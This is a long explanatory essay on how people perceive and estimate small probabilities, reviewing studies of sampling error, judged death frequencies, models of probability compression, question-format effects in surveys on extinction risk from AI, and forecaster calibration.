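Much of the gap comes from sampling error, since small samples often misrepresent the odds. The students in Haifa pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per choice, split between two gambles, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. About two thirds of those who tried the gamble with a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points saw only zeros, so rejecting it was reasonable given what they had seen. In the later analysis by Wulff and colleagues, people sampled a median of 20 times, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one of the possible outcomes.

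The problem is much worse at 1%. Someone who draws 20 times from a gamble with a 1% outcome has an 82% chance (0.99 to the power 20) of never seeing it. For a 0.1% outcome, the chance is 98%. The 18% of people who do see the 1% outcome see it in at least 5% of their draws, so nobody's sample shows a rate near 1%. It takes 69 draws to have an even chance of seeing a 1% outcome at least once, and 693 draws for a 0.1% outcome. Most people with modest experience therefore cannot tell a 1% outcome from a 0.1% one, even with a perfect memory and no bias.

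Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents can disagree about vaccines for this reason. At the time of their study, a US government website told parents that about 1 child in 14,000 had a seizure after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure, and may give the risk little thought despite knowing the statistic.

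Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling error is nearly the whole explanation. They reanalyzed the choices of the students in Haifa, replacing the true probabilities with the frequencies that each student had seen. Most of the choices then agreed with prospect theory, including its overweighting of small chances. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. In this experiment, 60% of choices contradicted prospect theory when it was applied to the true probabilities, but 63% agreed with it when it was applied to the students' own estimates.

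That evidence is weaker for very small chances. The gambles included outcomes with probabilities from 2.5% to 100%, and a correlation over such a wide range can be high even if people confuse similar small probabilities. The typical student's estimates were off by an average of 6 percentage points, several times the difference between 0.1% and 1%.

Sampling error doesn't fully explain the gap either. Wulff and colleagues picked out 3,681 choices in which the frequencies people had seen were within a tenth of the true values. These people still chose differently from those who had read the odds. When other researchers tried to reduce or eliminate sampling error, for example by requiring 100 draws, an average gap of 14.8 points remained.

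One reason may be that recent draws count more than early ones. In the Haifa study, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. Since a rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, people who rely on those draws tend to overlook it. However, Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing. People may stop when a run of good or bad results has convinced them. The last draws would then match the choice even if people remembered every draw equally well.

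People who sample may choose the button with the higher average payout so far, which doesn't require estimating how likely each outcome is. Of the published analyses that Wulff and colleagues collected, 12 concluded that people underweight the rare outcomes they have experienced and 14 concluded that they overweight them. It is therefore safer to say that people with little experience often act as if a rare event would not happen than to say that experience reverses the weighting curve.

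### Preference or difficulty?

Economists also disagree about why people overweight the small chances they read about. One explanation is that the extra weight reflects what people want, so a homeowner who pays $11,900 to avoid an average loss of $3,000 is buying peace of mind at an acceptable price. Another is that people find it hard to work out what a gamble is worth, in which case the homeowner is making a mistake and might welcome help.

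Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber support the second view in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023). They asked people to value gambles and then say how sure they were of their answers. People who were less sure changed their valuations less as the probabilities changed, so they overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones by more. Making the gambles more complicated had the same effect. Enke and Graeber suggest that people who do not trust their own calculation move their answer toward an intermediate default value.

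Suppose that slight doubt leads a person to give 95% of the weight to the true probability and 5% to a default of 50%. A 1% chance would then count as 3.45% and a 0.1% chance as 2.6%, which would nearly erase the tenfold difference between them. A 40% chance would barely change, to 40.5%.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested the role of difficulty in pricing lotteries by removing the risk. Participants priced lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" that paid the lottery's average for certain. The mirror of that lottery paid $2.50, but it was described as 10% of $25, so participants had to work out the amount. Attitudes toward risk should not affect the price of a mirror, yet participants priced mirrors almost exactly like lotteries, overvaluing those with small percentages and undervaluing those with large ones. People who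 made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from expected value with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behavior behind prospect theory comes from mistakes in handling complex descriptions.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on the paper, attributed the result to a confusing experiment. They found that 75% of participants had made errors on questions checking whether they understood the instructions, and that these people's answers produced the match between mirror and lottery prices. They also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Someone who misreads a mirror as the lottery it resembles will price both alike. Careless answers can also look like overweighting, because a mirror worth 25 cents can be priced at most 25 cents too low but much more than that too high. Among the 25% who made no errors, the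 typical participant priced mirrors close to their true value.

Oprea replied in March 2025 that the original finding still holds on average for that careful quarter. Oprea argued that the median hides this because the errors are lopsided, with a sizable minority going wrong in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and that the critics had overestimated how many participants were confused. The two sides are partly describing different features of the same data, since most careful participants can price a mirror correctly but the average is still distorted.

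The critics have the better case on whether mirrors and lotteries are equivalent. If most participants misunderstood the instructions, similar prices for mirrors and lotteries in the full sample cannot show that lotteries are as hard to understand as mirrors. But the critics' result does not show that how people weight rare outcomes outside the laboratory is a settled preference. People who misread an experimenter's instructions may also misread an insurance contract, and Enke and Graeber's findings do not depend on mirrors. Under either explanation, the weighting curve is a useful description of how people choose.

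### Choices and beliefs

People's choices don't show what they believe about the odds, because many other things affect those choices. Suppose a household will pay up to $120 a year for insurance against losing $3,000. If it weights chances in proportion to their size, it must think the yearly chance of the loss is about 4%. If it follows Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, the same payment implies a belief of 1%, and if it follows Prelec's curve, about 0.24%. The highest of these estimates is almost seventeen times the lowest, and all of them ignore dread, which could make the household pay as much to insure against a far smaller risk.

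A refusal to pay is just as hard to interpret. A homeowner without flood insurance may think a flood is practically impossible, may believe the chance is 1% but treat anything that small as zero, or may never have looked into it. Bets on long shots are also hard to interpret, because a gambler who takes poor odds on an outsider may know how rarely outsiders win.

Fox and Hadar asked participants to estimate the probabilities as well as to choose, so they could separate what people believed the probabilities were from how much weight people gave them. But stated estimates contain errors, which also usually make small chances look larger than they are.

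## Why are small probabilities usually judged too large?

People usually overestimate how often rare things happen and underestimate how often common things happen. Researchers call this pattern compression, because the judged probabilities lie closer together than the true ones. Unlike probability weighting, compression affects the estimate itself, so it matters to anyone who relies on someone else's estimate.

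### Judged causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 74 people in Oregon how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. They reported geometric means (averages taken on a logarithmic scale) to limit the influence of a few extreme answers. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, asked 45 students in Berlin about the same causes, telling them only that about 850,000 Germans die each year. The German figures are medians.

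| Cause | True US deaths | US answers, road figure given | US answers, electrocution figure given | True German deaths | German answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 5 | 331 | 85 | 2 | 15 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 | 0 | 0 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 | 7 | 10 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 | 4,086 | 250 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 21,820 | 400 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 | 47,276 | 10,000 |
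| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 | 410,869 | 50,000 |

The true American figures ranged from zero deaths a year (smallpox) to 1.74 million (all diseases), but the average answers of the group that knew the road-death figure ranged only from 38 to about 87,000. The German answers show the same pattern, though with smaller errors for the rare causes. The typical answer was too high for ten of the eleven causes that killed between 1 and 99 Germans a year, and too low for thirteen of the fifteen that killed more than 1,000.

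People were better at judging which of two causes of death kills more people. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a well-informed civic group. Ten of the pairs had a true ratio between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1, about the ratio of 1% to 0.1%. On average, 73% of the students and 81% of the league members picked the deadlier cause in these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Most people could therefore tell which risk was larger when the difference was about tenfold, but a substantial minority chose the smaller one.

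Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) also found that people's estimates were especially high for dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes, and especially low for quiet ones, such as diabetes and asthma. They suggested that unbalanced news coverage was partly responsible. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested this with the American data, the German data and a Swiss study of 85 people. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American answers showed a matching distortion. People's estimates followed the deaths they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances more closely than they followed the news. Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, and compression can leave rankings unchanged, so this finding is not evidence against compression.

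Even the common causes in the table have small probabilities. Stroke killed about 0.1% of Americans each year, but the typical answers imply a chance of 0.005% or less, at least twenty times too low. One group generally overestimated causes that killed fewer than roughly 800 people a year and underestimated more common ones, while the other group's answers changed from too high to too low at roughly 250. These thresholds correspond to annual chances of between one and four in a million. People judging a list of rare events therefore seem to pull their estimates toward the middle of the list, rather than raise them all toward 50%. They also seem to pull them toward any figure they already have, since the group that knew the larger figure gave higher answers for 34 of the 41 causes.

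### Random error near a boundary

Random errors can produce compression because an estimate near zero can be too high by much more than it can be too low. Someone judging a 1% chance can guess at most one percentage point too low but up to 99 points too high. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu used random error to explain compressed judgments in 1994.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, turned the idea into an exact formula. Suppose a person judges the chance of frost by going through m remembered days and counting the frosty ones, but misreads each memory with probability d. If the true proportion of frosty days is p, the person correctly counts a share 1 − d of the mp frosty days and wrongly counts a share d of the other m(1 − p) days. Dividing the total by m gives the average estimate:

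p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d − 2dp

If d is 5%, the average estimate is 5.9% for an event with a 1% chance and 94.1% for one with a 99% chance. For an event with a 50% chance, the average estimate is still 50%, because the errors in the two directions balance.

The formula implies that the errors should cancel in certain sums. By the rules of probability, the chance of a cloudy day plus the chance of a cold day equals the chance of a day that is both plus the chance of a day that is at least one of the two. Each side has two estimates, each with one extra d, so the two sides should still match on average. Costello and Watts checked this with 83 people who judged 12 pairs of Irish weather events. The sides differed by only 0.66 points on average on a 100-point scale. But in about half of the cases, the same people rated a combination such as "cloudy and cold" as more likely than one of its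 parts, which is impossible.

In a second experiment, with 66 people, the same difference averaged −3.9 points, and a related one that should also have been zero averaged +3.8. Costello and Watts pooled the two and reported −0.01, which makes the agreement look closer than it was for either one. Other results support the theory better. Four sums that should have equaled d averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, and two that should have equaled 2d averaged 48.7 and 52.7. A theory in which people use rough mental shortcuts would not predict this doubling.

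Based on these results, d is about 25%, which cannot be right for very rare events. At that error rate, people would on average judge a 1% chance to be 25.5% and a 0.1% chance to be 25.05%. In the American study, the higher of the two average answers for measles implies a chance of less than two in a million, so d could not have been larger than that. The formula also raises every estimate when the true chance is below 50%, so it cannot explain why people underestimate deaths from stroke. The weather experiments could not have revealed these problems, because participants had to answer in whole numbers from 0 to 100 and gave a multiple of five more than half the time.

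### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, trace compression to sensible caution instead of misreading. In their model, a person calls up N examples from memory or imagination, and the event occurs in S of them. Since a few examples are a poor guide, the person combines them with a prior, meaning an assumption made before looking at the evidence. The prior favors neither high nor low probabilities, and its strength is β:

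judged probability = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

Someone with a β of 1 who calls to mind 20 examples and finds no cases of an event will estimate its probability as 1/22, or 4.5%, instead of 0%. This is reasonable, because 20 examples will usually include no cases of an event with a 1% chance. The same person would need at least 98 examples to answer as low as 1%, and at least 998 to answer as low as 0.1%. On this account, people overestimate the probability of many rare events because they have seen too few examples to justify a lower number.

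The average answer in this model is (Np + β) / (N + 2β). This is the same as Costello and Watts's formula with d equal to β / (N + 2β), so average estimates of single events cannot distinguish the two models. The models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on a day that is already cloudy. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the sampler matched people's average conditional judgments better. Which model better matched the spread of individual answers depended on how many examples the researchers assumed people call up.

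The formulas also differ on the effect of experience. In the sampler, recalling more examples reduces compression because the prior counts for less. If people instead misread a fixed share of their memories, having more memories makes their answers vary less but leaves the average just as far off.

Another experiment by Lichtenstein and colleagues suggests that familiarity helps. They asked some students which of two English words is more common and by how much, and asked others the same about occupations. The judged ratios for words rose in proportion to the true ones, and those for occupations rose slightly too slowly. For causes of death, the line fitted to the students' answers gave about 1,000 to 1 when the true ratio was 102,000 to 1. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that people encounter far more words than workers or deaths. The experiment also makes it unlikely that people simply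 dislike writing large numbers, although the word ratios went only up to about 6,000 to 1.

### A straight line in log-odds

Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney proposed in 2012 that judged log-odds are a straight-line function of true log-odds:

log-odds(judged) = γ × log-odds(true) + (1 − γ) × log-odds(p₀)

Here p₀ is the crossover, the probability that people judge correctly, and the slope γ measures the distortion. When γ is 1, there is no distortion. When it is below 1, people compress differences and judge small probabilities too large. When it is above 1, they exaggerate differences and judge small probabilities too small. If γ is 0.6, a tenfold difference in the true odds becomes about a fourfold difference in the judged odds anywhere on the scale.

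The table compares this model with random misreading, using d = 5%, γ = 0.6 and p₀ = 50% so that the two nearly agree at 1%.

| True probability | Average estimate with random misreading | Estimate with the log-odds line |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 21% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.40% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 5.0% | 0.025% |

If people overestimate small probabilities because of random misreading, their estimates never fall below the misreading rate d, and estimates for probabilities below about 1% hardly differ. If their estimates instead follow the log-odds line, there is no such minimum, so a person who overestimates both 1% and 0.1% still treats them as clearly different.

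Neither model fully fits the judged deaths, which cover a range wide enough to test both. On a graph of true and judged deaths with logarithmic scales, the log-odds model predicts a nearly straight line for rare events, but Lichtenstein and colleagues found that a curve fitted significantly better. On the curve for the group that knew the road figure, the average answer rose by only about a quarter between 1 and 10 deaths a year, but about sixfold between 100,000 and a million. The flat stretch at the bottom looks like the floor that random misreading produces. But only the log-odds model, with its movable crossover, allows people to underestimate a 0.1% risk such as stroke.

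The movable crossover also makes the log-odds line easier to fit to almost any data, and the formula doesn't explain why estimates should be accurate at one probability and not another. One possible reason, which Hertwig and colleagues discuss, is that people who know little about a particular risk rely on what they know about similar risks. Someone who knows that diseases kill far more people than natural hazards, but knows little about asthma, can reduce their average error by guessing a number typical of diseases. This pulls estimates toward the middle of a category instead of toward 50%. The wording of a question can also affect where estimates are pulled, for example when a list of options pulls answers toward equal shares.

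### The mean and the median of a group

A group's average estimate can be too high even when its members have no shared tendency to overestimate. Suppose five judges put the chance of an event at 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, and the true chance is 0.1%. The median estimate is correct, but the mean is 0.29%, almost three times the true chance, because the 1% estimate raises the mean far more than the 0.01% estimate lowers it.

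The same happens in a large group. If the judges' estimates form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on a true value of 0.1% with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, about two thirds of them fall between 0.03% and 0.3%. The median is 0.1%, and the mean is the median multiplied by exp((σ ln 10)² / 2), where σ is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude. For σ = 0.5 the multiplier is 1.94, so the mean is about 0.19%.

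With a standard deviation of a full order of magnitude, two thirds of the answers lie between 0.01% and 1%. The median is still 0.1%, but the formula gives a mean of 1.4%, or about 1.2% if answers above 100% are lowered to 100%. Either mean is more than ten times too high. Most of the error comes from the roughly one judge in 44 who gives an answer of 10% or more.

This much scatter is plausible. When the Oregon students judged how many times deadlier one cause was than another, the median student was wrong by an average factor of 22.5. In the German study, even the group's estimates were off by an average factor of about three (0.49 orders of magnitude) across causes of death, cancers and infectious diseases.

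Averaging cannot explain the compression in the judged deaths, because both studies avoided ordinary means. But it can make other results look like bias, and a mean reported alone may greatly exceed what most of the group believes. Some forecasting teams correct their combined forecasts by moving them away from 50%, which is called extremising.

### Errors in the other direction

Compression describes the average judgment of events with a given true chance, so a person who states a very small probability has not necessarily overestimated. Suppose 900 factories each have a 0.1% yearly chance of fire and 100 each have a 1% chance, and an inspector puts a fifth of each kind in the wrong group. The inspector's estimates then show compression, averaging 0.28% for the safer factories, which is too high, and 0.82% for the riskier ones, which is too low.

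The inspector's low forecasts are nevertheless too low on average. The inspector gives 0.1% to 740 factories, of which 720 are safe and 20 are risky, and their true average is 0.12%. The 260 factories that get 1% have a true average of only 0.38%. The same mistakes look like overestimation if the factories are sorted by true risk, and like overconfidence if they are sorted by forecast. Sorting by forecast is the relevant method for someone who receives a forecast, because they know only what the forecaster said.

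Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal in the German data. When they started from people's estimates instead of the true figures, the causes of death that people thought rare were deadlier than estimated, and those they thought common were less deadly. They concluded that random error accounts for much of the apparent bias. Random error does not account for all of it, because the two curves were not mirror images.

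Some people underestimate small probabilities instead. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched a stream of displays and reported a relative frequency from the last one. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite. Confident experts can also underestimate the probability of outcomes they have ruled out.

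Other people answer zero. In the German study, leprosy had about five new cases a year, but the median answer was 0.75, so about half of the 60 participants gave a figure below one. Their median answer for diphtheria, which had about one case a year, was 1,000. A group's average can be accurate even when many of its members answer zero. If the true chance is 0.1%, and half of the group says 0% and the other half says 0.2%, the mean is correct although every member is wrong. Those who said 0% will have an infinite log loss if the event happens.

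## How much does the answer depend on how the question is asked?

Alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates who were neither experts nor superforecasters. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2%. The institute then surveyed the same group again, this time giving them ten examples of known probabilities and asking for answers in the form "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, 750,000 times lower than before, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, 600,000 times lower.

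The institute changed the examples and the answer format together, so the survey cannot show how much each contributed. People who get the same question twice may also suspect that their first answer was wrong. A cleaner experiment would use four separate groups, one for each combination of answer format (percentages or 1 in X) and examples (with or without).

The format could matter because most percentages in daily life lie between 1% and 99%. A person who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may therefore write 2%, whereas "1 in" followed by a blank makes people think of lotteries and encourages them to write a big number. People may also choose a bigger X because of the 1-in-X effect, in which a risk looks larger when written in that form, but this effect is far too weak to explain a gap of this size.

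The examples probably mattered too. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described another survey that left out the lowest examples. Several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they had been shown.

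Neither set of answers deserves much trust. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a chance of roughly 1 in 13,000 of dying out in any 78-year period. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but a chance of 1 in 15 million would make them more than a thousand times safer, even though they also face risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. People gave the first answers without any reminder of what a small probability looks like, and most changed their answers after getting one.

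Experts and superforecasters might react less strongly. Commenting in a personal capacity on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results, a staff member said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, because most experts already had considered views on extinction and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, their median chances of extinction from AI, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, would both become roughly 1 in 300,000.

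Nobody had tested this by September 2024, when Karger said the institute had not yet tried the examples on either group. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, still knew of only one observation of the effect.

### The number of options

People's estimates also depend on how a question divides the possibilities, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that when people assign probabilities to a list of events, their answers are biased toward equal probabilities, as if they started there and adjusted too little. In an earlier study, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the following week, and asked others how likely the week's highest temperature was to fall on a Sunday. The questions are equivalent, but people gave higher answers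 to the first, which suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't), than to the second, which suggests seven.

Fox and Clemen found less partition dependence among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed some. Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) showed participants a series of colored shapes and then asked how likely each feature was. The answers fell between the frequencies they had seen and an equal probability for each possible value. More confident participants were usually less biased.

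The log-odds line from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the effect on a rare event. Suppose the crossover is one divided by the number of options and the slope is again 0.6. Someone whose evidence supports a 0.1% chance would then answer 1.6% if the question has two options, 0.65% if it has ten and 0.25% if it has a hundred. A question about whether a disaster will happen has two options, so partition dependence pulls the answer toward 50%.

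### Naming the parts of an event

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) studied how probability judgments change when a question names the parts of an event, which they called unpacking. They asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. One group estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

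According to support theory, people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Naming the parts of an event usually brings more evidence to mind. If "the factory will close this year" has a support of 1 and "the factory will stay open" has a support of 99, the judged chance of closure is 1%. If fire, bankruptcy and a strike are named separately as causes and each has a support of 1, the judged chance rises to 3/102, or 2.9%. This also explains why people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against death from any cause.

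Unpacking an event into examples can also lower people's estimates of its probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged an event less likely when the question named only unusual examples of it, such as a few uncommon diseases followed by "any other disease".

People can underestimate causes that are left off a list. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often various problems keep a car from starting. When the list was complete, people assigned about 8% to the catch-all category "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the list, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. Someone who estimates the chance of a disaster by adding up the ways it could happen can therefore give too much probability to each listed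 way and too little to those left out.

### Fifty-fifty, rounding and zero

Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who answer 50% mean that they don't know. Fewer people answered 50% when they marked a scale than when they wrote a number in a blank. In a large American survey begun in 1997, teenagers put their chance of dying within a year at nearly 20% on average, partly because many of them answered 50%. The true rate at their age was below 0.1%.

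A few people who answer 50% because they have no idea can greatly raise a group's mean estimate of a small probability. If 95 people believe that the chance of an event is 0.1% and five others write 50%, the mean is 2.6%.

People's answers also cluster near 50% when they turn words into numbers. Many organizations use fixed terms for ranges of probability, such as "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Mandel and Irwin (2023) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. Those who saw numbers, with or without words, distinguished low probabilities from high ones better and were less likely to answer 50% than those who saw only words.

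Rounding can hide differences between small probabilities. Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski found in the 1990s that people taking an American survey mostly answered in steps of five percentage points, and used one-point steps only near 0% and 100%. Even rounding to the nearest 1% turns both 0.4% and 0.0001% into 0%. People may also round up, writing 1% for a one-in-a-million chance because they don't want to call the event impossible.

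Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Jürgen Maurer (2011) tested how many people who answer 0% actually believe the probability is slightly above zero. During the H1N1 swine flu pandemic, they asked people for their chance of catching the disease and of dying from it if they did. Everyone first marked a scale from 0% to 100%. Those who answered between 0% and 1% then saw a second scale with finer choices in that range, and fewer people answered 0% on it. The revised answers also predicted people's attitudes and reported behavior better than the first answers did, so at least some of the added precision was real and not just a result of showing people a list of tiny probabilities.

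### Response scales

On a 10-centimeter line from 0% to 100%, 1% is one millimeter from the 0% end and 0.1% is a tenth of a millimeter from it. Nobody can mark that difference by hand. A logarithmic line of the same length, running from 1 in 10 million to certainty, puts 1% about 7 centimeters along and 0.1% nearly 6. This leaves more room for small probabilities, but a person who marks the middle without much thought has answered about 1 in 3,000, while the same mark on the ordinary line means 50%.

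Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues (2000) tried a compromise, an ordinary scale with a magnifying glass drawn over its lowest part, which spread out the probabilities between 0% and 1% logarithmically. About 200 people, some veterans and their families and others from a university, judged six events on this scale, on two multiple-choice scales and by filling in "1 in X", then repeated the task about two weeks later. The magnified scale did about as well as the multiple-choice scales. Answers on all three scales matched people's direct rankings of the events better than the 1-in-X answers did, changed less over the two weeks and were less often missing or unusable. This is a reason to be wary of the public's figure of 1 in 15 million, which came from the 1-in-X format.

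A person can be consistent on each response scale and still give different numbers on different scales. In 1995, Slovic and John Monahan asked people how likely various psychiatric patients were to harm someone. The answers depended heavily on whether most of the scale covered small probabilities. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people did not have a consistent number in mind.

Another approach is to ask whether an event is more or less likely than a known risk. Karger demonstrated this in the interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez, the host, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then said that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez thought stings probably killed more people than lightning and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so the first guess was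 at least 20 times too low. The comparison helped because Rodriguez could reason about how stings compare with lightning. It is much harder to say how extinction compares with either.

In a research plan written with Avital Morris, the institute proposed testing such comparisons on top forecasters, including in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. According to the plan, people usually ignore very unlikely events, but when a question makes them think about one, they give it too much weight, whatever scale they answer on. By September 2024, an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger said that some ways of asking had produced more accurate small probabilities than others, but did not yet know whether the result would hold up.

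### What AI researchers said

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers about extinction in several ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. All of them divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each then answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the median answers listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

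| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |

AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, but had not published the results when Grace wrote the *FAQ* in October 2025.

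Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the answer to the question about losing control should be no higher than the answer to the general question. It was twice as high in both years. Naming a cause may have brought a vivid story to mind, as in the insurance study. Adding a time limit lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% but didn't change the median, perhaps because most people choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%.

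Partition dependence, the pull toward giving each option an equal probability, should have made answers higher on the yes-or-no questions, where an equal share is 50%, than on the five-option question, where it is 20%. The median answer was 5% for both kinds of question, except on the question about control. The pull was therefore probably weak, although the questions also differ in other ways.

The same researchers were much less consistent about dates. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first.

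Grace concludes that a median of at least 5% is robust to changes in wording. That is fair for the wordings tested, but respondents to every version had to give a percentage and saw no examples of small probabilities. Changing this format had a large effect on answers from the public.

The *FAQ* gives several reasons to think that researchers who wrote 5% did not mean something far smaller. Someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many gave 10% or more, which would be odd if 5% meant practically never. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers than those who had thought little, though they had probably come across other small risks along the way.

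The argument about whole numbers rules out rounding, but the critics worry instead that 5% feels tiny to anyone thinking in percentages. Karger cites an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of its causing extinction at around 15%. The comparison between researchers who had thought more about the subject and those who had thought less is stronger evidence, but people who worry about AI are also more likely to spend time thinking about it, which would raise the first group's answers.

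The median depends heavily on what people meant by 5%. If the lower half of the respondents, who all answered 5% or less, meant one in a million, the true median would be close to one in a million. Replacing those answers with zero would lower the mean on the general question by at most 2.5 points, from 16.2% to 13.7%. But the mean depends on the people who gave high answers, and some of those who wrote 50% may have meant that they didn't know.

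## How accurate are forecasters near 0% and 100%?

The most direct way to test calibration near 0% and 100% is to gather all forecasts of, for example, 2% and count how often the events happened. A 98% forecast that an event will happen is also a 2% forecast that it won't, so researchers often combine the two ends of the scale.

People who claim to be certain are wrong surprisingly often, but Canadian intelligence analysts hedged too much. Buyers in betting markets usually pay too much for bets on unlikely outcomes. Few of these records contain enough separate questions to test the accuracy of probabilities below 5%.

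### Tournament forecasters

On average, the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Moore and colleagues thus found only about two percentage points of overconfidence in the three years of data (they give 3% in their summary). The error was larger at the top of the scale. Outcomes that people rated 95% likely happened 90% of the time, so the forecasters were wrong twice as often as their forecasts implied. Outcomes that people rated 100% likely happened only 84% of the time.

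An answer of 100% was less reliable than an answer of 95%. More than 38,000 forecasts, about 7.8% of the total, claimed certainty, and some 6,000 of those were wrong. These forecasts were especially inaccurate when made soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to batters who swing for a home run and risk striking out. With a Brier score, moving from 95% to 100% improves the score by only 0.0025 if the forecaster is right, but worsens it by almost 0.1 if the forecaster is wrong.

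These errors were correlated. The project collected about 1,400 forecasts per question, and everyone who was sure of the same wrong outcome added an error, so a few surprises could account for many of the errors. An earlier analysis of the project's first two years, by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, found that outcomes rated at 95% happened about 85% of the time instead of 90%.

On a yes-or-no question, giving one outcome a 95% chance means giving the other 5%, so the project provides a usable test of forecasts at about 5% and another of claims of certainty. It provides much less evidence about forecasts of 1% or 2%. When Moore and colleagues studied how accuracy changed over time, they grouped all forecasts from 96% to 100% together, which mixes people who thought the other outcome had a 4% chance with people who thought it impossible.

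Superforecasters claimed certainty more often than other forecasters. In the paper's supplement, Moore and colleagues counted forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% on 73 yes-or-no questions from the second year. These made up 8.9% of 101,565 forecasts, and 61% of the 1,221 forecasters gave at least one. The median superforecaster gave them 9% of the time, compared with 2% for the median among other forecasters.

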